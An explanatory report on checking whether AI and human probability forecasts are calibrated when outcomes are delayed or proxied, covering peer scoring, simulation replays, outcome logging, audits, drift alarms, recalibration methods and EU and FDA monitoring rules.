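An operator who can't wait five years for an outcome may score a model's predictions against an early sign instead. Suppose that, in past records, half of the patients whose tumours grew in the first year died within five years, compared with 10% of the rest. A model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of dying within five years, and after one year the tumours have grown in half of them. The expected death rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%, which matches the prediction, so the model looks calibrated four years before the final outcomes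 are known.

This calculation assumes that

P(death | sign, prediction, treatment) = P(death | sign)

Tumour growth can substitute for death as an outcome only if, once someone knows whether the tumour grew, neither the model's prediction nor the treatment gives them any more information about the chance of death. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition of this kind for drug trials in 1989. Medical researchers call an early sign used this way a surrogate endpoint. A strong correlation between the sign and the outcome isn't enough, because a treatment can change one without changing the other.

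In heart medicine, drugs that improved an early sign turned out to increase deaths. Doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly gave them either the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, the drugs more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide and 26 among the 743 on placebo. A model that predicted few deaths among treated patients would have looked accurate if it had been scored on heartbeats instead of deaths.

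Past records can show whether an early sign predicted patients' final outcomes under earlier treatments. To check whether it also does so under a new treatment, someone has to follow at least some patients until those outcomes are known.

### Scoring people against each other

Some questions, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it, don't have even an early sign of the answer. Researchers have devised ways to score people's answers to these questions by comparing them with other people's answers, with the aim of rewarding honesty and effort.

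In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed one called Bayesian truth serum. It asks everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The group's prediction is the geometric average of its members' predictions, and people also earn points for predicting accurately. Suppose 40% of a group of engineers say a bridge is unsafe, but the group predicted 25%. Each engineer who said "unsafe" then earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 points. The other 60% said "safe", but the group predicted 75%, so they each earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Engineers who think the bridge is unsafe will expect that view to be more common than other engineers expect, so they should expect their honest answer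 to be more common than the group predicts.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend them for business or policy yet. Most tests of truth serum told people that honest answers would pay best, without explaining the scoring. In one experiment, people who didn't get this message said they would donate 77% of their earnings, people who got it said 47%, and people who had to hand over the money gave 44%. This is evidence that the message makes answers more honest, but not that the scoring does. In a test of a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less honest than people paid a flat fee.

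Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, splits forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested it in a randomized experiment with 1,284 people and ten questions that resolved within a month. One group could win a prize for matching the outcomes, another for matching the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized error scale where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the superforecaster group and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person forecast, the outcome group did slightly better than the superforecaster group.

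Lehmann points out a weakness in the design. Participants were predicting the superforecasters' forecasts, and the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when two groups have only each other's forecasts to predict.

Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting contest in August 2020. Two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in the United States, with and without policies such as a mask mandate. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of deaths were too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

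Those death counts could reveal the error because they were ordinary outcomes, but nobody can count the deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt. If both teams overrated stay-at-home orders for the same reason, reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it. Agreement between the teams shows that the method gives repeatable answers, which is useful to know, but those answers can still be wrong.

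Where the truth is expensive but possible to find, a better option that Lehmann mentions is to check only some of the forecasts, since a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty. For example, a science funder could ask experts whether each of ten studies would replicate, repeat one chosen at random, and pay the experts according to how well they predicted its result.

### Replaying a simulated world

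History runs only once, so nobody can observe what a different decision would have caused. A computer game can run again from any saved point. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use this to score causal forecasts at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their game is Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled nations found cities, trade and fight. The procedure is:

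1. Run a game to turn 60 and save it.
2. Give the forecaster a report on every nation's cities, money, technology and past events.
3. Ask for the probability of a later event, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. Copy the saved game and change one thing, such as switching one nation to a republic or giving it 500 gold.
5. Tell the forecaster about the change and ask the same question again.
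6. Play on from both copies and score each forecast against its own world.

On ordinary questions about the unchanged games, the average Brier scores of nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The models answered questions about the report itself almost perfectly, so misreading it can't explain much of the error.

Researchers can also use the simulation to check long-range calibration quickly. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis in which a model estimated the value that a nation's treasury had a 10% chance of falling below. For forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that value about half the time. Checking real forecasts of national finances that far ahead could take decades.

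The causal results are preliminary. Lee and colleagues tried only two kinds of change to the game, and they call these tests demonstrations. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on one set of ordinary questions, and 0.165 when they were reworded as "if" questions without changing the game. When the nation became a republic, the score was 0.360, so the difficulty came from the change and not the wording.

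Replaying a saved game many times could also show whether a forecast probability was accurate, which a single outcome can't. If a city fell in 700 of 1,000 replays with different random numbers, its chance of falling would be close to 70%, and researchers could compare a forecast directly with that figure. Lee and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

These results measure calibration only about Freeciv, a game with fixed rules and scripted nations that don't adapt as human rivals would. Across 30 models, scores on the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. Models that are good at one tend to be better at the other, but the game alone isn't enough for choosing a forecaster for real decisions.

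### Does calibration carry over to harder questions?

The remaining substitute is a track record on similar questions. AI systems now match superforecasters on ordinary questions about public events, and a buyer may hope they are as good on conditional questions, causal questions and questions whose outcomes are decades away.

A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a blog post based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. Newer models are probably better, but the staff still considered them worse than top superforecasters and were preparing a new test. Until the results of that test are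 available, a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well a system will do on conditional ones.

A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition never comes true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) therefore distinguishes forecasts that are correct for conditions people can observe from forecasts that are also correct for conditions they can't observe.

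Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when an epidemic is bad. Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and would kill 100,000 and 20,000 people without a mandate. A mandate prevents 10% of deaths. The government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The expected deaths are then

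with a mandate: 0.8 × 90,000 + 0.2 × 18,000 = 75,600

without a mandate: 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000

Both forecasts are correct and would score well over many epidemics, but a minister who compared them would conclude that mandates double the number of deaths.

Alexander suggests asking an AI system for many conditional forecasts that also hold other facts fixed, such as how severe the wave is. In the example, comparing severe waves only with severe waves gives 90,000 deaths against 100,000, and that difference is the true effect. This works only if the forecaster includes every fact that influences both the decision and the result.

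*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from the company FutureSearch, restricts causal forecasts to cases where one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to undo. A forecaster who already knows everything the decider knows learns nothing new about the state of the world from the choice. These restrictions are sensible, but only the chosen option will ever produce an outcome.

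Forecasters with a good general record can still do badly in one field, such as AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved one, and Alexander cites the forecast as a failure.

One such miss is fairly strong evidence in favour of someone who had said 50%, because that person gave the event ten times as much probability, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters were miscalibrated. Alexander adds that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. That makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although the misses aren't independent, because faster progress than expected would make many forecasts wrong at once.

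The result also depends on the wording of the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. That has now happened. A Metaculus question (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof an AI found with a mathematician's guidance wouldn't count. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

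Forecasts for the middle of the century are harder still to judge, because no AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a record at that range. An operator can compare calibration at one month, six months and two years to see how quickly it gets worse, but extending that trend to thirty years is a guess. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, but they acknowledge that the gains may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead. They argue that even this would be very valuable because so many lives are at stake.

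### Questions that nobody can ever score

No simulator can replay Roman history to show whether the Republic would have survived if Julius Caesar had died in Gaul. For the question of whether it is wrong to farm fish, people don't even agree on what kind of fact would settle it.

Some people argue that probabilities for such questions are still useful because people have to act. A family that stops life support relies on an estimate of the chance of recovery, and once they stop it, nobody can ever check that estimate. They would still have to decide if nobody gave them a number. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed a theory that supports this view. They treated a probability as a degree of belief, which shows in the bets a person would accept. On their account, a 30% chance has a meaning even if the event can happen only once. The number often doesn't have to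 be precise. Someone who sees a 30% chance that fish farming is a serious wrong, and who can easily eat something else, would probably make the same choice at 20%.

Others reply that a probability has no testable meaning if nothing could ever count against it. Richard von Mises held that probabilities belong only to long series of similar events, so a probability for Caesar's case alone would make no sense. The betting account has trouble here too, because somebody has to settle the bet. De Finetti himself wanted probabilities only for events that people could verify. If one adviser gives 30% for an event nobody can verify and another gives 90%, no future record will show which of them to trust.

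The argument from action is a good reason to state such numbers, but not to call them calibrated. Peer scoring doesn't change this. *Surprising Popularity* points out that methods like truth serum need no later answer and so could apply even to the morality of abortion. There, they would produce a careful measurement of opinion.

Many questions about values contain factual parts that can later be checked against outcomes. A town council deciding whether to close a street to cars can get forecasts of next year's injuries with and without the closure, and later score the forecast for the option it chose. Its members still have to argue about how many minutes of extra driving are worth one injury avoided, because the forecasts can't settle that.

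## Building a system that collects outcomes and uses them

Before launch, an operator has to plan how to collect outcomes, because nobody can later recover a probability or an action that wasn't recorded. Few developers seem to do this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

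A project on road crashes illustrates many of the steps. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a commercial model called Jev to read 195,857 police reports from Texas. For each report, Jev was given 16 yes/no questions, such as whether a driver was using a phone, and gave the probability that each answer was yes. People then read a sample of the reports and answered the same questions. Their answers are a substitute outcome, because they show what the officer wrote and not what happened on the road.

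### Write a prediction that can resolve

A prediction should specify an event, a deadline, a source for the outcome and a rule for unclear cases. A lender might use "This borrower will be at least 90 days overdue at some point in the 12 months after the loan starts, according to the payment ledger". If people will act on the prediction, it should also state whether the probability is the risk with or without that action.

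The main choice is how long to wait before checking a prediction against the outcome. An outcome measured over a longer period is usually closer to what the operator cares about, but it delays every check. A lender, for example, can have the model predict default within three months as well as within 12, and get its first outcomes nine months sooner.

The operator should test the wording on old cases before launch. Rafe and Das found that their question about aggressive driving also flagged police chases, so they reworded it to exclude chases and reran 2,000 reports. Among the 13 reports that mentioned a chase, the number Jev flagged fell from four to one, while its answers to 14 other questions hardly changed.

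If people who resolve the same cases often disagree, the wording has probably failed. Rafe and Das's readers agreed on 99.0% of their answers, although most of the cases were easy. The researchers left out the 48 answers still in dispute. An operator who has to drop many more than that will have calibration figures only for the clear cases.

### Log it before the outcome

For each prediction, the log should hold:

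- an identifier for the case, the time of the prediction and its due date
- the probability before and after any correction, without rounding
- the version of the model and of the correction
- the inputs as the model received them, including any that were missing
- what people saw and what they did about it
- the chance that the case had of being picked for an audit

Rafe and Das used a fixed version of Jev and recorded the version the service reported on every call, so that they would notice an unannounced update. Saving each prediction's inputs also matters, because organisations correct their records later. A hospital that rebuilds the inputs from its current records may include a test result that arrived after the prediction.

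Rounding can make calibration impossible for rare events. Jev gives probabilities in steps of 0.01, and in 2.4 million answers it never gave zero. The official crash records list phone use in only 0.43% of crashes. If that is the true rate, Jev's average probability will be more than double it even if Jev gives every report 0.01.

The inputs may also contain personal details. Rafe and Das sent nearly 500,000 reports to the model's provider with only the names and phone numbers removed. Later, before anyone outside the research team read a report, they screened it for leftover names, addresses and similar details, and withheld 137 of 640 reports as a result. They advise others to run this screen before the first call to the model.

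A log fails if it omits any prediction the system issued, or if someone can edit an entry after the outcome is known. Storing entries in an append-only file prevents the second problem.

### Link outcomes when they arrive

A shared identifier lets the operator match each outcome to its prediction. Each outcome needs its own date and source, and a later correction should be a new entry so the old one stays visible.

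A missing record doesn't mean the event didn't happen. In Texas, the share of crash records with an empty written report fell from 8.24% in 2017 to zero in 2025. Anyone who counted an empty report as "no phone use" would see phone use rise over those years even if drivers hadn't changed. Official records can also leave out events. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Jev's agreement with the official record on drug involvement was 0.48, while its agreement with people who read the reports was 0.96.

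The operator should track the share of due predictions that have a recorded outcome, overall and for each important group. If that share drops from 95% to 70% at one branch of a bank, the operator should first suspect a fault in the link to that branch's records.

### The delay trap

Outcomes that arrive on time and without errors can still mislead if one kind is recorded sooner than another. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans, each with a 10% risk of default within a year, and the defaults come evenly through the year. The lender records each default as soon as it happens, but doesn't count any loan as repaid until the year is over.

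| How the lender scores the group | Defaults | Loans counted | Apparent default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month six, resolved loans only | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Month six, treating the other 95 as repaid | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Month 12, all loans | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The solution is to score every loan in a group on the group's due date, not before. The lender scores January's loans the following January, even those that defaulted in March. To check the model sooner, the lender needs a separate prediction with an earlier due date. If the model also gave each of 100 loans a 5% risk of default within six months, five defaults by month six would match that prediction.

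The same error can occur after the first year. Suppose the lender has been making 100 such loans a month for years and then doubles that to 200. Six months later, about 15 loans default in a month, ten of them from the larger new groups. The loans that finish their year that month come from an old group of 100, and 90 of them are repaid. Scoring only the loans that resolve that month gives a default rate of 15 out of 105, or 14.3%, although every loan still has a 10% risk. The growth in lending alone raised the figure, and a lender that recalibrated on it would start turning away good borrowers.

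### Pay for missing outcomes with a random audit

Some outcomes cost money to learn. A company can phone customers to ask whether their problem went away, or pay an expert to check an assistant's answers. If the budget is limited, the operator should pick cases at random but give a higher chance to those where the model's probability is near 50%. These cases need extra weight because a rate near 50% takes more outcomes to estimate than one near 95%, and because they are often rare. For every question, Jev gave fewer than 3% of the reports a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so a plain random sample of 400 reports would contain about a dozen of them at most.

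Suppose an assistant assigns a 95% chance of being right to 9,000 of its answers and a 50% chance to another 1,000. The company audits 2% of the confident answers and 20% of the unsure ones.

| Stated probability | Answers | Audited | Right | Weight of each audited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,000 | 180 | 162 | 50 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 5 |

The unsure answers are calibrated, but only 90% of the confident ones are right. To estimate overall accuracy, the company has to weight each audited answer by one over its chance of selection, which gives (162 × 50 + 100 × 5) / 10,000 = 86%. Without weights it would get 262 out of 380, or 69%. A plain random sample of 380 would have contained only about 38 unsure answers, and the margin of error for that group would have been 16 percentage points instead of 7.

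Because of the weighting, Rafe and Das's 2,416 usable judgments gave about as much precision as 1,265 from an even sample. They also kept adding reports to whichever probability ranges were short of cases, so they couldn't calculate each report's exact chance of selection and had to construct weights afterwards. An operator can avoid this by setting each report's chance of selection in advance and then selecting at random using those chances.

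Every group of answers should have some chance of being audited. If nobody ever audits the answers that the model is surest about, its most confident mistakes go unnoticed, and weighting the other answers can't correct for the gap. Auditors should not see the model's probability, which could influence them. The work can be quick, since Rafe and Das's three readers took a median of 7.4 seconds per judgment, or about 3.4 hours each in all.

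An audit is unreliable if many of the selected cases never get an answer, because customers who don't pick up the phone may differ from those who do. When acting on a prediction changes the outcome, an audit also can't show what would have happened without that action. Finding out requires withholding the system's output in some randomly chosen cases, which in medicine can harm patients.

### Set an alarm for lost calibration

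The operator has to decide how bad the calibration figures must get before someone investigates. Testing every day at the usual 5% significance level is a poor rule because, over a year, it will almost certainly produce false alarms even if the model stays perfectly calibrated.

Factories have long used a chart called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small, lasting changes. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted it to calibration. The operator first chooses an error worth detecting, such as odds that are really twice as high as the model states. A stated 20% has odds of 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 2 to 4, or 33%. For each outcome, the chart adds

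W = ln(probability of the outcome if the odds are doubled / probability of the outcome as stated)

If the event happens, W is ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51. If it doesn't, W is ln(0.667/0.8) = −0.18. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

If such events happen 20% of the time, W averages −0.04, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If they happen 33% of the time, W averages 0.05 and the total climbs.

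To set the alarm level, a computer simulates thousands of outcomes for each new batch of predictions, assuming the stated probabilities are right. The alarm level is the value that only a small share of the simulated totals, for example 0.5%, exceed. In Franck and colleagues' simulations, that setting produced a false alarm about once in 205 to 234 batches when the model was calibrated. When the true odds were double the stated ones, the alarm came after an average of 37 batches of one outcome each, or 20 batches of three.

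A hospital that checks one batch a day at this setting has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital can make false alarms less frequent, but real problems will then take longer to detect. Each chart detects one kind of error (predictions that are too low, too high, too extreme or not extreme enough), and running all four can produce up to four times as many false alarms.

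Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, offers a stricter guarantee with a method called PITMonitor. The operator chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. It works like this:

1. When an outcome arrives, find the probability that the model had given to that value or anything lower. If a forecast put a 30% chance on a temperature of 12°C or less, and the temperature was 12°C, the number is 0.3.
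2. Rank this number among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Bet a stake on where the next rank will fall, using the pattern of past ranks. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and make no profit on average.
4. Raise the alarm when the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. With fair bets, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20.

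Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, so the method spreads its original stake over all possible starting times.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 outcomes before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in the other 96.2%. Detection took an average of 77 outcomes after a sudden change, 189 after a gradual one, and 1,919 when the change began in a small part of the data and spread. An older method, ADWIN, did better on this test, raising false alarms in 0.9% of streams, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115 outcomes. But ADWIN has no guarantee for monitoring without an end date, and it monitored the model's errors instead of its calibration. Four other methods, with their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of the streams.

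PITMonitor detects changes, so it won't detect a model that has been equally overconfident since launch, and it may raise an alarm when calibration improves. It can also be slow to raise an alarm after a long stable period. The CUSUM chart compares predictions with outcomes directly, so it can detect a model that was miscalibrated from the start. The CUSUM chart is the better first choice for most operators. PITMonitor suits those for whom every false alarm is seriously disruptive, for example because it takes a system out of service.

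### What a month's delay does to an alarm

Neither method can react until outcomes arrive. Lafrance and colleagues measured the effect of this wait in a May 2026 simulation. Their model predicted whether people in the technology industry had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In the simulation, people whose condition interfered with their work gradually became less likely to seek treatment. The share of the model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78% to 69%. The researchers had set an alarm to go off after a drop of more than five percentage points.

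The alarm first went off after about ten days when outcomes arrived instantly, and after about 17 days when they arrived a week late. When they arrived a month late, it never went off. Methods that monitored only the inputs gave no reliable warning either.

The alarm did not go off partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. With a month's delay, the newest outcomes available at the end came from the first few days, when the model was still doing well. In a longer run, the alarm would presumably have gone off about a month late. It also tracked the accuracy of positive predictions, not calibration. Still, at 300 simulated cases a day, a month's delay means another 9,000 predictions before anyone finds out that the model has got worse.

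An operator whose outcomes arrive slowly can test the model on simulated changes before launch. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the links between treatment and five of their model's most important inputs, one at a time. Only weakening the link with the condition's effect on work pushed the share of positive predictions that were correct below their chosen limit of 70%. This happened when the link was about a third weaker, although the figure ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated runs. An operator who knows this can pay for a small, frequent audit of the cases that depend most on that input.

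### After an alarm

The quickest response is to refit the probabilities to recent outcomes and carry on. Franck and colleagues think it is probably better to ask people who know the field what has changed, such as the model, the season or the kinds of case. The log can help narrow down the cause.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The errors begin with a new model version | An update without recalibration | Restore the old version or fit a new correction |
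| The errors are confined to a new kind of case | Use outside the original group | Stop giving probabilities for those cases until enough outcomes arrive |
| The errors are in cases with missing or late inputs | A broken data feed | Repair the feed |
| The share of predictions with an outcome has changed | A fault in linking or record-keeping | Repair the link and score again |
| The event became rarer after staff began acting on alerts | Successful prevention | Estimate the risk without the alerts before changing anything |
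| The errors are similar everywhere and nothing else has changed | A real change in how common the event is | Recalibrate |

### Recalibrate

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, adjusts every probability with one formula. It works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one. The number a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. Fitting the correction means finding the a and b that make the past outcomes most likely. Take a system whose 0.8 predictions came true 70% of the time and whose 0.2 predictions came true 20% of the time. The best fit is a = −0.27 and b = 0.81, which turns 0.8 into 0.7 and leaves 0.2 unchanged. It also turns 0.95 into 0.89, but no outcome near 0.95 went into the fit, so this correction is reasonable only if the errors there follow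 the same smooth curve.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose 100 predictions each at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 came true 55%, 70% and 60% of the time. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and corrects both to 65%. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more outcomes than methods that assume a particular curve, and merging groups can remove real differences between cases.

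Rafe and Das tried both methods on Jev, whose probabilities averaged 4.8% when the true rate was 2.7%. They fitted each correction on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. Since one report could supply up to 16 answers, they kept all the answers from a report in the same half, so that no correction was tested on reports used to fit it. Both methods cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.023 to 0.007.

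They also fitted a separate logistic correction for each of the 11 questions with at least 20 "yes" answers in the sample. This reduced the error for ten of them and slightly increased it for the question about vehicle defects. The other five questions had too few "yes" answers for a separate correction. An operator with few outcomes should start with the logistic method, which has only two numbers to fit, and consider the isotonic method once there are many hundreds of outcomes across the whole range of probabilities.

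### Adjusting ranges when outcomes come late

Online conformal prediction works well for weather forecasts, but it overshoots when outcomes come late. For example, a daily 90% temperature range might grow by 0.09°C after a miss and shrink by 0.01°C after a hit. If conditions change so that every range misses until it is 0.9°C wider, reaching that width takes ten misses.

If each outcome arrives the next day, the ranges are wide enough again after about ten days. If outcomes take 30 days, the range stays the same for the first 30 days and is wide enough by day 40, after ten misses have come in. By then the system has issued 40 ranges that miss, and the outcomes of the last 30 have not arrived yet. Each of them adds another 0.09°C, so the range ends up 3.6°C wider instead of 0.9°C. Removing the extra 2.7°C at 0.01°C a day takes about nine months.

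A smaller step reduces the overshoot but slows the response. With steps one fifth the size, the range ends up 1.4°C wider, but 80 forecasts miss instead of 40. The long-run guarantee still holds for the forecasts that have resolved, but it does little to help someone using the ranges in the meantime. If some outcomes arrive sooner than others, the operator should wait until each forecast's due date to adjust for it, or the delay trap will affect this method too.

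### When not to recalibrate

Fitting a correction to flawed outcome data makes good probabilities worse. An operator should not recalibrate if the outcomes come only from cases that someone selected and there are no weights to correct for the selection, or if people changed the outcomes by responding to the predictions. If a data feed is broken, the operator should wait until it is repaired, because a correction fitted before then will be wrong afterward.

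A correction is specific to one version of one model. Rafe and Das had two leading language models answer the same questions as Jev, and one of them was already calibrated. Applying Jev's correction to that model would have worsened its calibration.

The operator should also keep some outcomes out of the fitting, to show outsiders that the correction works.

### Abstain, widen or hand over

Even a calibrated system will have low confidence in some cases, and it can pass those to people. The operator has to choose a rule for when to do this, and a limit on the overall error rate is a bad rule for rare events. If 2% of reports mention a wrong-way driver, a system that always answers "no" misses every one of them but is wrong only 2% of the time, so it would meet a 5% limit with no human review.

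Jev flagged some reports as a probable "yes". Rafe and Das accepted the flags with the highest probabilities and had people read the other flagged reports. They used half of the reports to choose a cutoff at which at least 90% of the accepted flags would be right, then measured the results on the other half.

| Question | Flags that were right | Flags that people must read |
|---|---|---|
| Hit and run | 99% | 0% |
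| Alcohol | 88% | 5% |
| Medical emergency | 78% | 14% |
| Witness mentioned | 84% | 19% |
| Seat belt not worn | 29% | 64% |
| Wrong-way driving | 42% | 72% |

An agency could let Jev handle hit-and-run reports nearly alone but would save little work on wrong-way driving. The seat-belt figure is very uncertain because the sample contained only five true cases.

Cutoffs like these depend on outcomes that will go out of date. If outcomes stop arriving, a monitoring chart stays flat, as it would for a healthy system. The operator needs a separate alarm for missing outcomes, such as a warning when a system that normally links 250 outcomes a week links fewer than 100. It also helps to give each calibration check an expiry date based on how fast calibration has drifted in the past. After that date, the system should stop presenting its probabilities as calibrated and do one of three things.

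The system can abstain, which is the right choice if a wrong probability is worse than none. It can also widen its ranges, which for a yes/no event means showing a range of probabilities. If past checks found errors of up to ten percentage points between one check and the next, an 80% prediction becomes "70% to 90%". Moving the probability towards 50% is a poor alternative, since a 1% risk moved halfway there would become 25.5%.

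Or the system can hand cases to people, if enough reviewers are available. A system that handles 1,000 cases a day and passes on a fifth of them needs staff for 200 reviews a day. This isn't automatically safer, because people may be no better calibrated than the system, as with the lawyers who overrated their own cases. The main advantage is that reviewers can record what they find, so the system starts receiving outcomes again. If reviewers see only the cases the system is unsure about, the new outcomes will cover only those, so they should also get a few randomly chosen cases that it is confident about.

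### Who has to collect the outcomes

Often the company that builds a system has no access to the outcomes, while the organisation that uses it has the records but no statisticians. Regulators are still working out what each should do.

The US FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued on 30 September, noted that developers test many AI medical devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked what people measure after release, where they get the data, how they include clinical outcomes in updates, and what triggers a closer look. The document was for discussion only and proposed no rules. Comments closed on 1 December.

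The American Hospital Association (2025), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, said that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell. It wanted vendor standards that set performance measures and thresholds for further evaluation, require vendors to keep users informed, and call for more monitoring of riskier devices. It pointed out that hospitals often can't see inside a model to find its flaws, and that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff for continuing checks.

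The association has an interest in moving the cost to vendors, but its point about small hospitals is strong. A hospital with few patients has few outcomes, so it couldn't check a model well even if it had the staff. A vendor could pool outcomes from many such hospitals if the hospitals send them. The association's request to exempt decision-support tools, where a clinician independently reviews the recommendation, is harder to defend. A clinician who reviews a recommendation may still be unable to tell whether a "30% risk" is really 15%.

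Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system, or from other sources. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For a system sold to estimate risk, performance should include calibration, but the definition doesn't mention it.

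Law enforcement is an exception. The European Commission's *Recital 155* states that monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from police and similar users, so the provider of a risk score for police may never get the outcomes that would show whether the score is calibrated.

The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

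| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI built into products covered by EU safety law |

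The first date comes from FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the guidance deadline from the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, and the last two from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The date for AI built into certain regulated products is disputed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty for these systems as in force since 2 August 2026, two years before the general date for them. A provider of such a product should get legal advice now rather than rely on the 2028 date.

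A buyer can settle much of this in the contract, whatever the law requires. The contract should specify the outcome, who records it, how soon it reaches the vendor, and who pays for audits. It should also give the buyer a copy of the log and advance notice of every new model version. Without these terms, a hospital that wants to check its vendor's claims may have the outcomes but not the probabilities to compare them with.
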